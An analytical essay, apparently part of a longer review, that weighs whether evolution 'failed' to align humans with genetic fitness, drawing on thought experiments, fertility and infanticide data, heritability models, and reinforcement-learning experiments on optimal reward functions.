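Sucralose is a less convincing example of a proxy that lowers fitness. Many people choose diet drinks to avoid gaining weight, and where food is plentiful, staying slim may help them stay healthy and find a partner. A starving person who lived on sucralose would soon die, but one who knew the difference would choose sugar, because hunger and the fear of death are drives too. People use what they know about food to satisfy wants they already have. Contraception is a better example because it separates sex from having children, which directly affects fitness.

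### Soares's thought experiments

Unlike a tongue, a person can reason about evolution. Soares's 2022 thought experiments are about what people would choose after thinking it over.

In one of them, somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does everything the enjoyment evolved to do, such as making you settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module does this by calculation and with more foresight. The offer also includes exactly enough extra attractiveness to make up for any partners you would lose by not enjoying art. Soares would refuse. Since accepting would not reduce fitness, the refusal reflects only the value that people place on beauty for its own sake.

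Another thought experiment separates love for one's children from interest in their genes. Soares asks parents to imagine that their children are about to move from biological bodies to silicon, leaving their genomes behind, and asks whether they would protest that this destroys almost everything of value. He expects that they would go on loving their children. But if selection acts on heritable traits rather than on DNA molecules, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because children who kept traits such as their mother's temper in silicon, and could pass them on, would have kept much of what selection propagates.

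Adoptive parents commonly love children who are no more related to them than any stranger, so parental love doesn't depend on shared genes. But many couples go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adoption. They seem to want a child who is biologically theirs, even if they would love an adopted child just as much once it arrived.

Soares's sharpest hypothetical offer is that you be killed now and replaced by a being, made from your atoms, that would do as much for the IGF of your genes as those atoms could. Someone who cared only about IGF would find this about the best offer possible, but most people would presumably be horrified. The offer tests whether IGF outweighs everything else a person cares about, including staying alive.

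People might refuse only because they don't want to die. Soares says he would eagerly accept the same deal if the replacement pursued what he would want after ideal reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long. He therefore objects to the replacement's goal. If someone would refuse both deals, the experiment reveals little about whether they want to spread their genes. Similarly, a mother who would not agree to die and be replaced by a more skilful parent may still love her children more than anything else.

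The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people care only about IGF. They are much weaker evidence about how large a part children and kin play in what people want, and Soares readily grants that many people care a lot about having children.

### Sperm and egg donation

Sperm donation offers a man something similar to these imaginary deals but requires far less of him. He can have many children whom other people will raise. In the United Kingdom, for example, clinics may use one donor's sperm to create up to ten families. If each family has one or two children from his sperm, the donor has about fifteen, far more than almost any man raises himself. Men who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay to donate, but sperm banks generally pay or compensate donors instead.

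A participant in the alignment debate who looked into sperm banks found that the payment to donors is weaker evidence about men's motives than it seems. Banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, and customers then pass over a substantial fraction of those accepted. Donors must also give sperm regularly and abstain from orgasm between donations, which can make it harder to find a partner. So the money may go to a few unusually suitable men while others volunteer and are turned down. But this can't explain why so few men have had their sperm tested to find out whether a bank would take them, since a test is a small burden compared with the genetic benefit of fathering fifteen children.

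Legal limits can't explain the lack of interest either, because most men never come near them. An exception is a man who had fathered at least 550 children when a Dutch court ordered him in 2023 to stop offering his sperm to new parents. His case shows that some modern men could father hundreds of children if they tried, but hardly any of them try.

Egg donation is a poorer test of whether people want to spread their genes. It requires hormone injections and a minor operation, so a woman who wants more genetic children may still refuse because of the discomfort and risk.

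Men who donate sperm may do so for reasons unrelated to fitness, such as earning money or helping people who couldn't otherwise conceive. Some may also like the idea of having descendants they never meet. Other men decline, reasonably, because they wouldn't trust strangers to raise their children well. These men want to be fathers and to pass on their way of life, which is different from wanting more copies of their genes.

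### Whether wanting children counts

The best evidence on the other side is that most people want children and work hard to raise them. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala separates three desires: to have sex, to have children, and to care for and protect children, including other people's. Contraception interferes only with the connection between sex and the other two. Sotala thinks the desire for sex could never have been enough by itself to pass on genes, because a newborn needs years of care and dies if nobody wants to provide it.

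Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. The other 78% had children or wanted them. Some of those parents presumably didn't plan their children, so the share who actively wanted them is somewhat lower, but still likely a majority.

In polls in rich countries, the average ideal number of children is usually between two and three. That is more than people typically have, which supports the claim that human motives are close to fitness. But people also want to stop at a number well below what a prosperous couple could raise. The economist Theodore Bergstrom describes a view that fits these answers, in which people value children as one consumer good among many rather than as their reason for existence.

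*Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares since marked as deprecated, describes a minority who make every major life decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Such people surely exist, so it is wrong to claim that no human could have this aim. But someone who fully shared evolution's standard would also be eager for a technology that let them have a hundred thousand children, and few parents of large families seem to want that.

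In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell thinks that people commonly used to pursue something like IGF consciously. He cites the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies. Noble families did want heirs badly, but many left nearly everything to the eldest son and sent younger children into the Church, where they were not supposed to have children. This kept the estate whole and may even have helped the family line to last, but it suggests that they cared about the house and its rank at least as much as about the number of their descendants.

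In an exchange about the same essay, Cannell gave the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived to ensure the success of their children and kin. He considered this a clear case of explicitly aiming at genetic fitness. He argued that it would be ridiculous to require the Sumerian to have the modern concept, because nobody had it until 1964.

Cannell is right that people can want something without having the scientific concept of it. People wanted water long before anyone knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. But if you want water and find out that the clear liquid in your glass is something else, you stop wanting to drink it. So one can ask what the Sumerian would do after learning about genes. If he discovered that one of his sons was another man's, he might care a great deal, as many men do today, and that reaction would fit a desire for fitness. But he might not care if he learned that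 he could father fifteen more children who would grow up among strangers and never know him, which is not how someone who wanted fitness would react.

Another critic argued that the desire for children, like the desire for sex, is a proxy for spreading one's genes, and is only a little less obviously misaligned. It often leads parents to do everything they can for one or two children, the critic said, when having fifteen, of whom eight survive, would spread their genes much further. Sotala replies that selection favoured the desire for children just as it favoured dark colouring in moths in sooty areas, so a person who wants children is doing what selection favoured.

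The disagreement is partly about how to describe the outer objective. If it was "care about having children", most people pass the motive test. If it was IGF, people's motives are close to it in ordinary life but differ from it in unusual cases, such as sperm donation. The first description, Sotala's, is less plausible because selection favoured the desire for children only as far as it led to more surviving descendants and kin. A genetic variant that made people love babies but raise fewer of them would have disappeared.

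Cannell's case doesn't depend on what people want, because he judges alignment by outcomes. But his example of the Sumerian shows that "humans don't want to spread their genes" is too strong. Many people want, for its own sake, something that overlaps heavily with spreading their genes.

### Infanticide and other old ways to limit families

People limited their families long before the recent burst of technology, including contraception, to which Yudkowsky dates the break between human behaviour and IGF. Cannell writes that forms of the condom go back at least 5,000 years, and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Sotala's main evidence is that people killed newborns or withheld care, which can limit the number of children even without any contraceptives.

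He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a book that reports infanticide in several South American societies. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, and often buried the babies born from these affairs. Two anthropologists who studied the Ayoreo in the 1980s found that 54 of 141 births, or 38%, ended in infanticide.

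*Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) cites other anthropological work that fits these numbers. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado's study of the Ache found that, before outside contact, 14% of boys and 23% of girls died by homicide before the age of ten. The average is close to a fifth, though it includes older children as well as newborns. Estimates of infanticide among modern foragers range from 15% to 50%, so the Ayoreo figure is high but consistent with them.

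Kimbrough and colleagues also report that anthropologists and archaeologists broadly agree that people in the Pleistocene kept their numbers down. Besides infanticide, the likely methods were abstinence, abortion, and breastfeeding for years, which delays the next pregnancy. By one estimate, the population grew by only 0.001–0.003% a year. At the faster rate, it would have taken about 23,000 years to double. Disease, accidents and hunger could also have kept growth this slow, so the rate doesn't prove that people limited their families on purpose.

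Sotala's history therefore seems right in outline, but its implications for motives depend on why people killed newborns. Quillette's *The Tragedy of the Unwanted Child* (2018) recounts a case from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's work with the Yanomami of the Amazon. A woman called Bahimi killed her newborn son and explained in tears that she had no choice. She was still nursing an older child, who would have had to share her milk. Suppose the older child has an 80% chance of surviving if nursed alone, but each child has only a 35% chance if she nurses both. She can then expect 0.8 surviving children if she keeps one and 0.7 if she keeps both. A mother in this position can leave more descendants by killing a baby than by keeping it, whatever her reasons.

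*Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 paper, explains infanticide along similar lines. In most animal species that practise it, mainly unrelated males kill the young, but among humans it is most often mothers, because children need so much care for so long and a mother in desperate conditions has few alternatives. The paper adds that contraception, abortion and institutions that take in unwanted children have made infanticide far rarer.

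Parents also may not always have made the decision. Kimbrough and colleagues note that other members of an Ache band attended births, and they suggest that elders may have chosen which babies lived. They concede that the evidence for their theory, in which elders singled out the children of violent men, is largely circumstantial. But if other people had a say, some of the killings are weak evidence of what the parents wanted.

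From this record, Sotala concludes that evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that how many children they want depends on their circumstances. Foragers have to carry small children and feed them well into their teens, so they prefer small families. Farmers can put children to work early, so they prefer large ones. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that growing wealth is returning people to forager habits. If so, modern couples with one or two children are weighing things much as their distant ancestors did, and their small families don't show that human motivation has failed.

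This corrects the idea that contraception suddenly freed people from having as many children as they could, but it doesn't show that people want what selection favours. A commenter on Sotala's post replied that the ancestral drives persist but their consequences have changed. A forager who spaced her births four years apart may have raised as many children as anyone in her position could, whereas a couple in Stockholm who stop at two could have raised several more. The same way of weighing children against other things can serve fitness well in one environment and badly in another, which is what defenders of the evolution argument mean by a proxy.

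### Status

Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* gives the desire for status as an example of a drive that seems to have survived the move to modern life. The signs of high status vary greatly between cultures, from money to military success to technical skill, but human brains still learn to recognize them. People also plan for status over decades, in careers with no equivalent in the ancestral environment. Tyre thought this counted against the usual story that evolution failed at alignment.

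Tyre later called the post badly written and restated its point more narrowly, saying that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept into a long-term goal. He was responding to a claim he had sometimes heard, that evolution could only have made people want things close to the senses, such as the taste of sugar, and never anything as abstract as IGF. Male sexual desire fits that claim fairly well, since a man attracted to a woman's looks doesn't usually stop finding her attractive when he learns that she is infertile. The desire for status doesn't fit, because people work for prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre said explicitly that his point doesn't mean that evolution aligned humans with IGF.

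Tyre's critics doubted that status is a single target. One wrote that most people have a collection of loosely related motives, and that nobody has defined status well enough to check whether those motives aim at it. Tyre had raised a similar worry himself, that he might be defining the target to fit whatever people evolved to seek. If they had evolved to seek something slightly different, we might now call that "status".

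Another critic agreed that people pursue status but denied that this counts as a success for evolution, because status was useful only as a way to leave descendants. The critic guessed that in the modern world status is correlated with reproductive success far too weakly to justify how much people care about it. Birth records from Sweden and several other modern populations support this guess. A lawyer who works until midnight to become a partner, and postpones having children until it is too late, is good at pursuing status, but at the expense of her fitness.

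Tyre's narrower point survives this objection, but it doesn't explain why evolution made people want something as abstract as status and not fitness. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that the brain produces a reward when another person, especially a friend or an idol, seems to feel good while thinking about you. The reward first comes from meetings in person and then extends to similar situations, such as praise online. He thinks this works because your idea of your own happiness overlaps with your idea of someone else's. Nothing comparable happens when a person's genes become more common, so Byrnes doubts that the same mechanism could have produced a desire for IGF.

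## Population models: whether selection will raise birth rates again

Low fertility may be temporary. People who want many children tend to have more of them, and if the children inherit that wish, each generation will contain more people who want large families. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell treats this as evolution's last safeguard. He writes that some people consciously try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, and the genes behind this aim would inevitably become more common if other reproductive drives failed too often. A commenter on the essay applied the same argument to groups, predicting that populations with few children will die out and populations with many will replace them.

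How soon this could happen depends mainly on how much family sizes differ and how strongly children take after their parents.

### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict the result of selection with a short formula:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

- *R* is the response, the change in the average of a trait from one generation to the next.
- *h*² is the heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from their genes.
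- *S* is the selection differential, the gap between the population's average and the parents' average, counting each parent once per child.

The formula follows from the Price equation if the environment stays the same and offspring resemble their parents to a constant degree.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 couples, 20 have no children, 30 have one, 30 have two, 10 have three and 10 have four. They have 160 children, an average of 1.6 per couple. But the average child grows up in a family of 2.5 children, because the ten largest families have 40 of the 160 children and the childless couples have none. So *S* is 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. If heritability is 0.2, *R* is 0.18, and the next generation will average 1.78 children.

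The table continues the example for three generations, assuming that *S* stays at 0.9.

| Children per couple | Heritability 0.05 | Heritability 0.2 | Heritability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| After one generation | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| After two | 1.69 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| After three | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.41 |

If a generation lasts 30 years, fertility rises above the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman within 60 years when heritability is 0.3, but takes 360 years when it is 0.05.

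The result depends just as much on how much family size varies. If 40 of the couples have one child and 60 have two, the average is still 1.6, but *S* drops to 0.15. At a heritability of 0.2, fertility then rises by only 0.03 per generation. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that something like this has happened, with birth control making family size vary more while only some couples used it, then less once nearly everyone did.

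### A forecast with heritable fertility

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds the breeder's equation to the UN's population model. The UN had assumed that fertility in countries where it had already fallen would fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let it evolve, with a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results if births happen independently at a constant rate. This makes *S* exactly one child, whatever the average is, so fertility in their model rises by 0.3 children per woman every generation, without limit.

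Their median forecast for the world's fertility rate by 2100 is 2.21, compared with 1.82 in the original model. Europe's is 2.46 instead of 1.83, and North America's is 2.67 instead of 1.85. World population reaches 12.4 billion by then instead of 11.3 billion, and has less than a 5% chance of levelling off this century.

The heritability figure is the midpoint of a range from 0.2 to 0.4, which comes mostly from studies of twins and families. In 1930, for example, Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had. Among Danish twins, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the country's birth rate fell, then rose to 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Collins and Page have a good explanation for the rise. Selection had long since removed most variants that reduced the number of children under the old conditions. Contraception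 and new ways of life then let other variants affect family size for the first time.

But the figure may be too high. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015) warn that twin and family studies rely on problematic assumptions. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that estimates the genetic share at about 0.15, which would halve the predicted recovery.

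Forecasts of this kind have also done badly so far. Collins and Richards (2013), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a then-recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a genetically driven recovery to above-replacement fertility. Most such rises have since reversed. The world's fertility rate has already fallen to about the level that Collins and Page predicted for 2100, and it is still falling.

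Collins and Page admit that they assume no new lifestyles or shocks that lower fertility. They add that contraception and careers for women have not deterred the people who still have large families. Only a different kind of influence could lower these people's fertility. Smartphones, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect of speeding up the decline, might be an example.

### Why inheritance does not guarantee growth

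Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, accept that fertility runs in families but deny that this must make a population grow. Their model has two types of women, one with high fertility and one with low. It counts only daughters, so one daughter per woman is replacement. In the simplest version, the daughters of low-fertility women always have low fertility themselves. The population then grows in the long run only if

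*p* × *F* > 1

Here *F* is the number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and *p* is the chance that each daughter also becomes a high-fertility woman. If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters become high-fertility women, the product is 0.96, so each generation of high-fertility women is smaller than the last even though they have more than enough daughters to replace themselves.

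A fuller version lets people switch between high and low fertility in both directions. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of these daughters adopt high fertility. With these numbers, high-fertility women eventually make up about three quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by just over 1% per generation. Mothers' and daughters' fertility are closely correlated throughout, so such a correlation in real data doesn't show that a population will recover.

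However, the population in this example would grow if 82% of high-fertility women's daughters also had high fertility, instead of 80%. Selection could also raise *p*, since families whose children keep high fertility leave more high-fertility descendants than other families. Arenberg and colleagues allow *p* to change and find that decline can still continue, but only if the product stays below one permanently.

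The better reason to expect decline is that fertility is falling in high-fertility populations too. Arenberg and colleagues compared how many children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries. The number fell between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, defined by region, religion, schooling and whether the women lived in a town. If even the high-fertility type averages less than one daughter per woman, the population will shrink even if every daughter is the same type as her mother.

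### Religious groups with large families

A group with very large families can grow even if many of its children leave. If women have three daughters each, just over a third of the daughters need to stay for the group to grow. The usual examples are the Amish in North America and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, and most children in both groups stay.

In principle, one group that keeps growing is enough to end a global population decline. Suppose a group has 400,000 members, its women have three daughters each, and 80% of the children stay in it. The group would multiply by 2.4 each generation and outnumber today's world population within twelve generations. If only 40% stayed, it would multiply by 1.2 and take about 55 generations.

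Ordinary religious families in the United States don't fit this pattern. Arenberg and colleagues report that women who attended services had more children than those who didn't, but that fertility in both groups fell by about 20% between the 1940s and 1970s birth cohorts. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

These figures are a poor guide to strict groups, which limit their children's contact with outsiders. One of Cannell's critics argued that no community is immune to outside influence, and that complete isolation would require a rigidity that the rest of society would not allow. That is a guess, but growth would also cause difficulties. A group of 400,000 can rely on its neighbours for most hospitals, power stations and scientific research, but it would have to provide much more of these itself if it grew to four billion.

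This kind of growth also doesn't have to involve genes for wanting children. Amish children learn their way of life from their parents and neighbours, and Amish genes become more common along with that way of life.

### What selection is changing now

Geneticists can look for current selection by checking whether people with certain variants have more children. They often use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants on a trait. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated such a score for education in Iceland. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, mainly because they started later. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only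 part of the genetic influence on education, and Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* examined scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people in the United Kingdom. Several scores shifted by around 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or differences in who joined the study could explain some of the change.

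Neither study shows exactly which traits are changing. The commentary *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* points out that a polygenic score can reflect family culture or choice of partners instead of an effect of the genes themselves.

The traits that selection favours may have little to do with wanting children. One commenter on Cannell's essay suggested, for example, that men who forget to use condoms are probably becoming more common. *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023) used data from 785,604 people and found 43 regions of the genome linked to childlessness or to the number of children people have. These regions are also linked to the timing of puberty, sex hormones and the age at menopause, among other things. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting*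 (Fieder and Huber, 2026) found that people with a genetic tendency to prefer immediate rewards also tend to have variants linked to an earlier first birth.

So selection could raise fertility without giving anyone the aim that Cannell describes. It would favour any trait that leads to more births under present conditions, which could be impatience as easily as a wish for descendants. In the terms of the alignment debate, traits like impatience would be new proxies for genetic fitness.

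Selection for the physical ability to conceive has weakened. *Population decline* describes a couple who could not conceive naturally but have three children with medical help, and a highly fertile couple who choose to have none.

The direction of selection isn't stable either. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* found that variants linked to schooling became more common over the long term, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) found that the effect of education differs by sex. Among Estonians born between 1925 and 1977, the women with the least education had the most children throughout, but among men born since the 1950s, university graduates generally had the most.

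### Whether selection can keep up with culture

The Estonian records also show that cultural change can easily outpace selection. At every level of education, women who had their first child early had more children in total. But among women with higher education, the average age at first birth rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977.

Kong and colleagues make a similar comparison for intelligence tests. They estimate that selection could be lowering scores by 0.3 points per decade. But measured scores rose by about three points per decade between 1932 and 1978, probably because of changes in people's surroundings.

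The world's fertility rate has fallen from 3.3 children per woman to about 2.2 since 1990, or by roughly 0.9 per 30-year generation. Even under Collins and Page's generous assumptions, selection would raise it by only 0.3 per generation.

Robin Hanson is suspicious of the predicted recovery for this reason. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he observes that selection didn't visibly reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fall in fertility over the last few centuries, and asks why it should do so now, though he allows that it may. One of the two researchers who made the heritability forecast replied that anyone who expects a lasting decline has to explain how culture could keep cancelling an effect that accumulates with every generation.

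That is a fair challenge, because fertility cannot fall below zero. Suppose culture stops changing when women have 1.2 children on average, and selection then adds 0.15 children per generation. Fertility returns to replacement after six generations, or 180 years. By then each new generation is about a sixth as large as the one at the start. Geruso and Spears (2023) worry that a much smaller population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. But a sixth of eight billion is over a billion people, far more than the population of any other great ape species.

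A recovery in birth rates therefore seems likely if culture and technology stay the same for a few centuries, but both have been changing. According to *Techno-natalism* (2025), reproductive technology already accounts for around 6–7% of births in Israel and Denmark, and lab-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs and gene editing may follow. Parents who could edit embryos might spread a variant in one generation, where selection would take dozens. They would presumably choose variants for health or looks, whether or not these led to more grandchildren.

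### Descendants without DNA

Technology could also let people reproduce without passing on their genes. One critic asked Cannell to imagine that people learn to copy their minds onto computers, decide that this is better than having a body, and reproduce only digitally. If evolution's objective is the number of human genes in existence, humans would then fail at it completely, however well they had done before.

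Cannell found this absurdly specific. He thought copying a mind might never be cheap enough for everyone, and he doubted that everyone would choose it over having children. Some peoples still have no contact with industrial society, so he expected this change to leave many people behind too, and biological humans to survive alongside the digital ones.

The critic replied that uploading was only one example of what might happen because people don't care about their genes as such. Suppose parents could change a great many of a child's genes to make it cleverer, stronger and taller, and to protect it from most genetic diseases. The critic would do this and still feel that the child was their own. Many parents would probably agree, and if each generation made further changes, little of the original genome might remain after several generations. This could happen without anyone giving up family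 life, which makes it more plausible than a mass move to computers.

Cannell's more general answer to all such scenarios is that a future that hasn't happened is not evidence. He considers it circular to count a predicted extinction as part of the case for expecting one. TekhneMakre's reply, that what people want is already observable, applies here too. Cannell's rule also excludes the predicted recovery in fertility.

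Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can say whether a descendant without DNA would count as a success. In the history of animals, evolution selected only genes made of DNA, so "genes made of DNA" and "genes made of anything" fit the record equally well as descriptions of its objective. Byrnes compares this to reinforcement learning, where past rewards often don't determine how to extend the reward to new situations.

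The maze agent that learned to head for red doors raises the same question. We can ask its designers whether they wanted doors or red things, but evolution has no designer to ask. If Byrnes is right, a digital future would be neither a clear failure nor a clear success by evolution's standard.

### Whether evolution favours whatever persists

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, goes further and argues that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, not just genes. This includes things that arise easily, last a long time or cause copies of themselves to be made. Genes do well by this standard, but so do some tools and ideas, and even rocks that have come to rest at the bottom of a mountain.

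Grace thinks humans are doing astonishingly well by this standard. They have far fewer children than they could, but they have a fair chance of spreading to other stars and lasting an extremely long time, which very few things could ever do. She finds it striking that urges that worked 200,000 years ago have brought a species so close to this. She accepts that humans may destroy themselves first, and that a species obsessed with its own survival would probably do better.

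Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on genetics and AI, replied that this is group selection, the old mistake of explaining traits by their benefit to the group or species. Selection favours relative fitness, and the Price equation has no term for a species' continued existence. A trait that helps the species but leaves its carriers with fewer descendants will therefore disappear, like TekhneMakre's gene B.

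Gwern is right about how human brains evolved. A variant that made people slightly better at outbreeding their neighbours would have spread even if it made humanity less likely to reach the stars. But another commenter thought his reply missed Grace's point, because she had deliberately chosen a wider meaning of "natural selection". In that wider sense, selection favours whatever lasts. This is true by definition, but the standard is so easy to meet that a boulder that stays in place for a hundred million years has met it better than humans have so far.

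Another reader was not surprised that people want to survive and settle the galaxy, because both would help with almost any goal. A person needs to stay alive whether they want to write music for as long as possible or have a million descendants. A species that spreads through space may therefore have almost any goal.

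## Experiments: what selection and training put into an agent

Nobody can rerun human evolution with different drives to see how many people result. In computer experiments, researchers choose the outer objective, so they can compare it directly with what an agent ends up pursuing.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell suggests that a mind that aimed only at IGF would probably have failed, and that evolution did better by giving people many overlapping drives. He doesn't say why such a mind would fail. Experiments with simple learning agents suggest a reason, and when that reason stops applying.

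### The optimal reward problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Programmers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked whether a different reward might work better. They distinguished fitness, the experimenter's score for the agent's whole life, from reward, the only signal the agent learns from.

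A fuller account by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal reward function, which in simplified notation is:

*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], taken over all *r* in *R*

- *R* is the set of reward functions the agent could have. Each one, *r*, assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in.
- *h* is the history of the agent's life when it learns from *r* in a randomly chosen environment.
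- *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life.
- E is the average over many environments and lives, and "arg max" picks the *r* for which this average is highest.

The experiments run one search inside another. During its life, the agent searches for behaviour that brings reward, while the experimenter, in evolution's place, searches for the reward that leads to the most fitness. Because *R* includes the option of rewarding fitness directly, the best reward in *R* must do at least as well as that option. The experiments test whether some other reward does better.

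### Why an agent should mind being thirsty

In the 2009 experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 6 × 6 squares, which barriers divide into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions stay fixed during a life but vary between lives. The rules are:

1. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one time step and adds one to its fitness.
2. Eating fails if the agent is thirsty.
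3. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average.
4. Drinking adds nothing to fitness.

An agent that stays beside the food soon becomes too thirsty to eat, so it has to keep walking between food and water.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number from −1 to 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They also chose good learning settings for each function, so that none would lose just because its settings were poor. The best one was:

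| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. That row penalizes thirst by 0.04, although thirst isn't part of the fitness score. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst.

A reward based only on fitness is the same in every hungry state. An agent that has just drunk gets no sign that drinking helped until it has crossed the grid and eaten, and it has to learn the connection from many such trips. With a thirst penalty, drinking raises the reward at once. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that changes from one life to the next. The need for water is the same in every life, so the search could build it into the reward.

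The size of the penalty matters too. With some other reward functions, agents spent far more time free of thirst but ate less, because the reward made avoiding thirst too attractive. So the best reward contains a proxy, but only a narrow range of weights on that proxy beats rewarding fitness.

A second experiment produced something like play. The grid had two boxes, and when the agent opened a box containing food, the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately. In one version, there was no food during the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness at the time, and they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Anyone who watched only the first half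 would have concluded that these agents were pursuing the wrong thing.

### Limited agents

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent rewarded only for eating does worse than one that moves at random. The agent moves among three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square, and the model it plans with doesn't record where it has just looked.

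Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. They kept expecting food where they had found it before, and got stuck. Agents that moved at random ate 60.5. Agents with the best reward ate 408.7, and that reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to doing something the agent had not done recently as to eating.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested whether the benefit comes from the agent's limitations. The experiment used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random, whatever its reward. An agent that planned eight or more steps ahead could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward did better than rewarding it only for eating. Between these extremes, a reward for exploring helped, sometimes as much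 as two extra steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the less limited an agent is, the less its designer gains by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, had reached a similar view about people. They argued that if someone fully understood how the world works, wanting only to have as many descendants as possible would serve their fitness better than also valuing food and sex for their own sake. Without that understanding, it is useful to value these intermediate steps.

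Cannell's claim is therefore plausible for early humans, who knew nothing about genes and could hardly have calculated how a meal or a friendship would affect their descendants. It is less plausible for people today, who know about genetics and sperm banks, and for whom the proxies that suited foragers may be a poor design. Even so, a modern person who wanted only to spread their genes would presumably still benefit from feeling hunger and pain, because people are still far from perfect planners.

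### The best reward in a different world

The search for an optimal reward tests each candidate only in the environments the experimenter chose. Suppose the rules in the corridors changed so that a new worm always appeared immediately on the same square. An agent rewarded only for eating would do badly under the old rules, but under the new ones it would need to find the worm only once and could then eat at every step. The reward that was best under the old rules gives 0.147 for eating again and nothing for repeating the action, but about 0.49 for an action the agent last took two steps ago. An agent with this reward would keep leaving its food to explore, although exploring was now useless.

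A proxy can also keep working when the environment changes. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room in the middle, where the agent could not tell two squares apart. Agents rewarded only for eating kept going in and out of the same side of the room, expecting to come out on the other side. The best reward discouraged the agent from going where its predictions had been wrong, so it took the longer route around the room.

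The researchers then tried that reward in a second world, which had no dark room but had a giant fan that blew the agent away from the worm.

| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only for eating | 14 | 34 |
| Best reward for the dark room | 90 | 78 |
| Best reward for the fan | 90 | 81 |

The dark-room reward did nearly as well in the second world as the reward chosen for that world. The two worlds look different, but in both, the agent's model is wrong about one area, and avoiding that area solves the problem. A proxy is likely to work in a new world if the reason it worked in the old one still holds. The thirst penalty, for example, would keep working if the food and water moved, but not if the water became poisonous.

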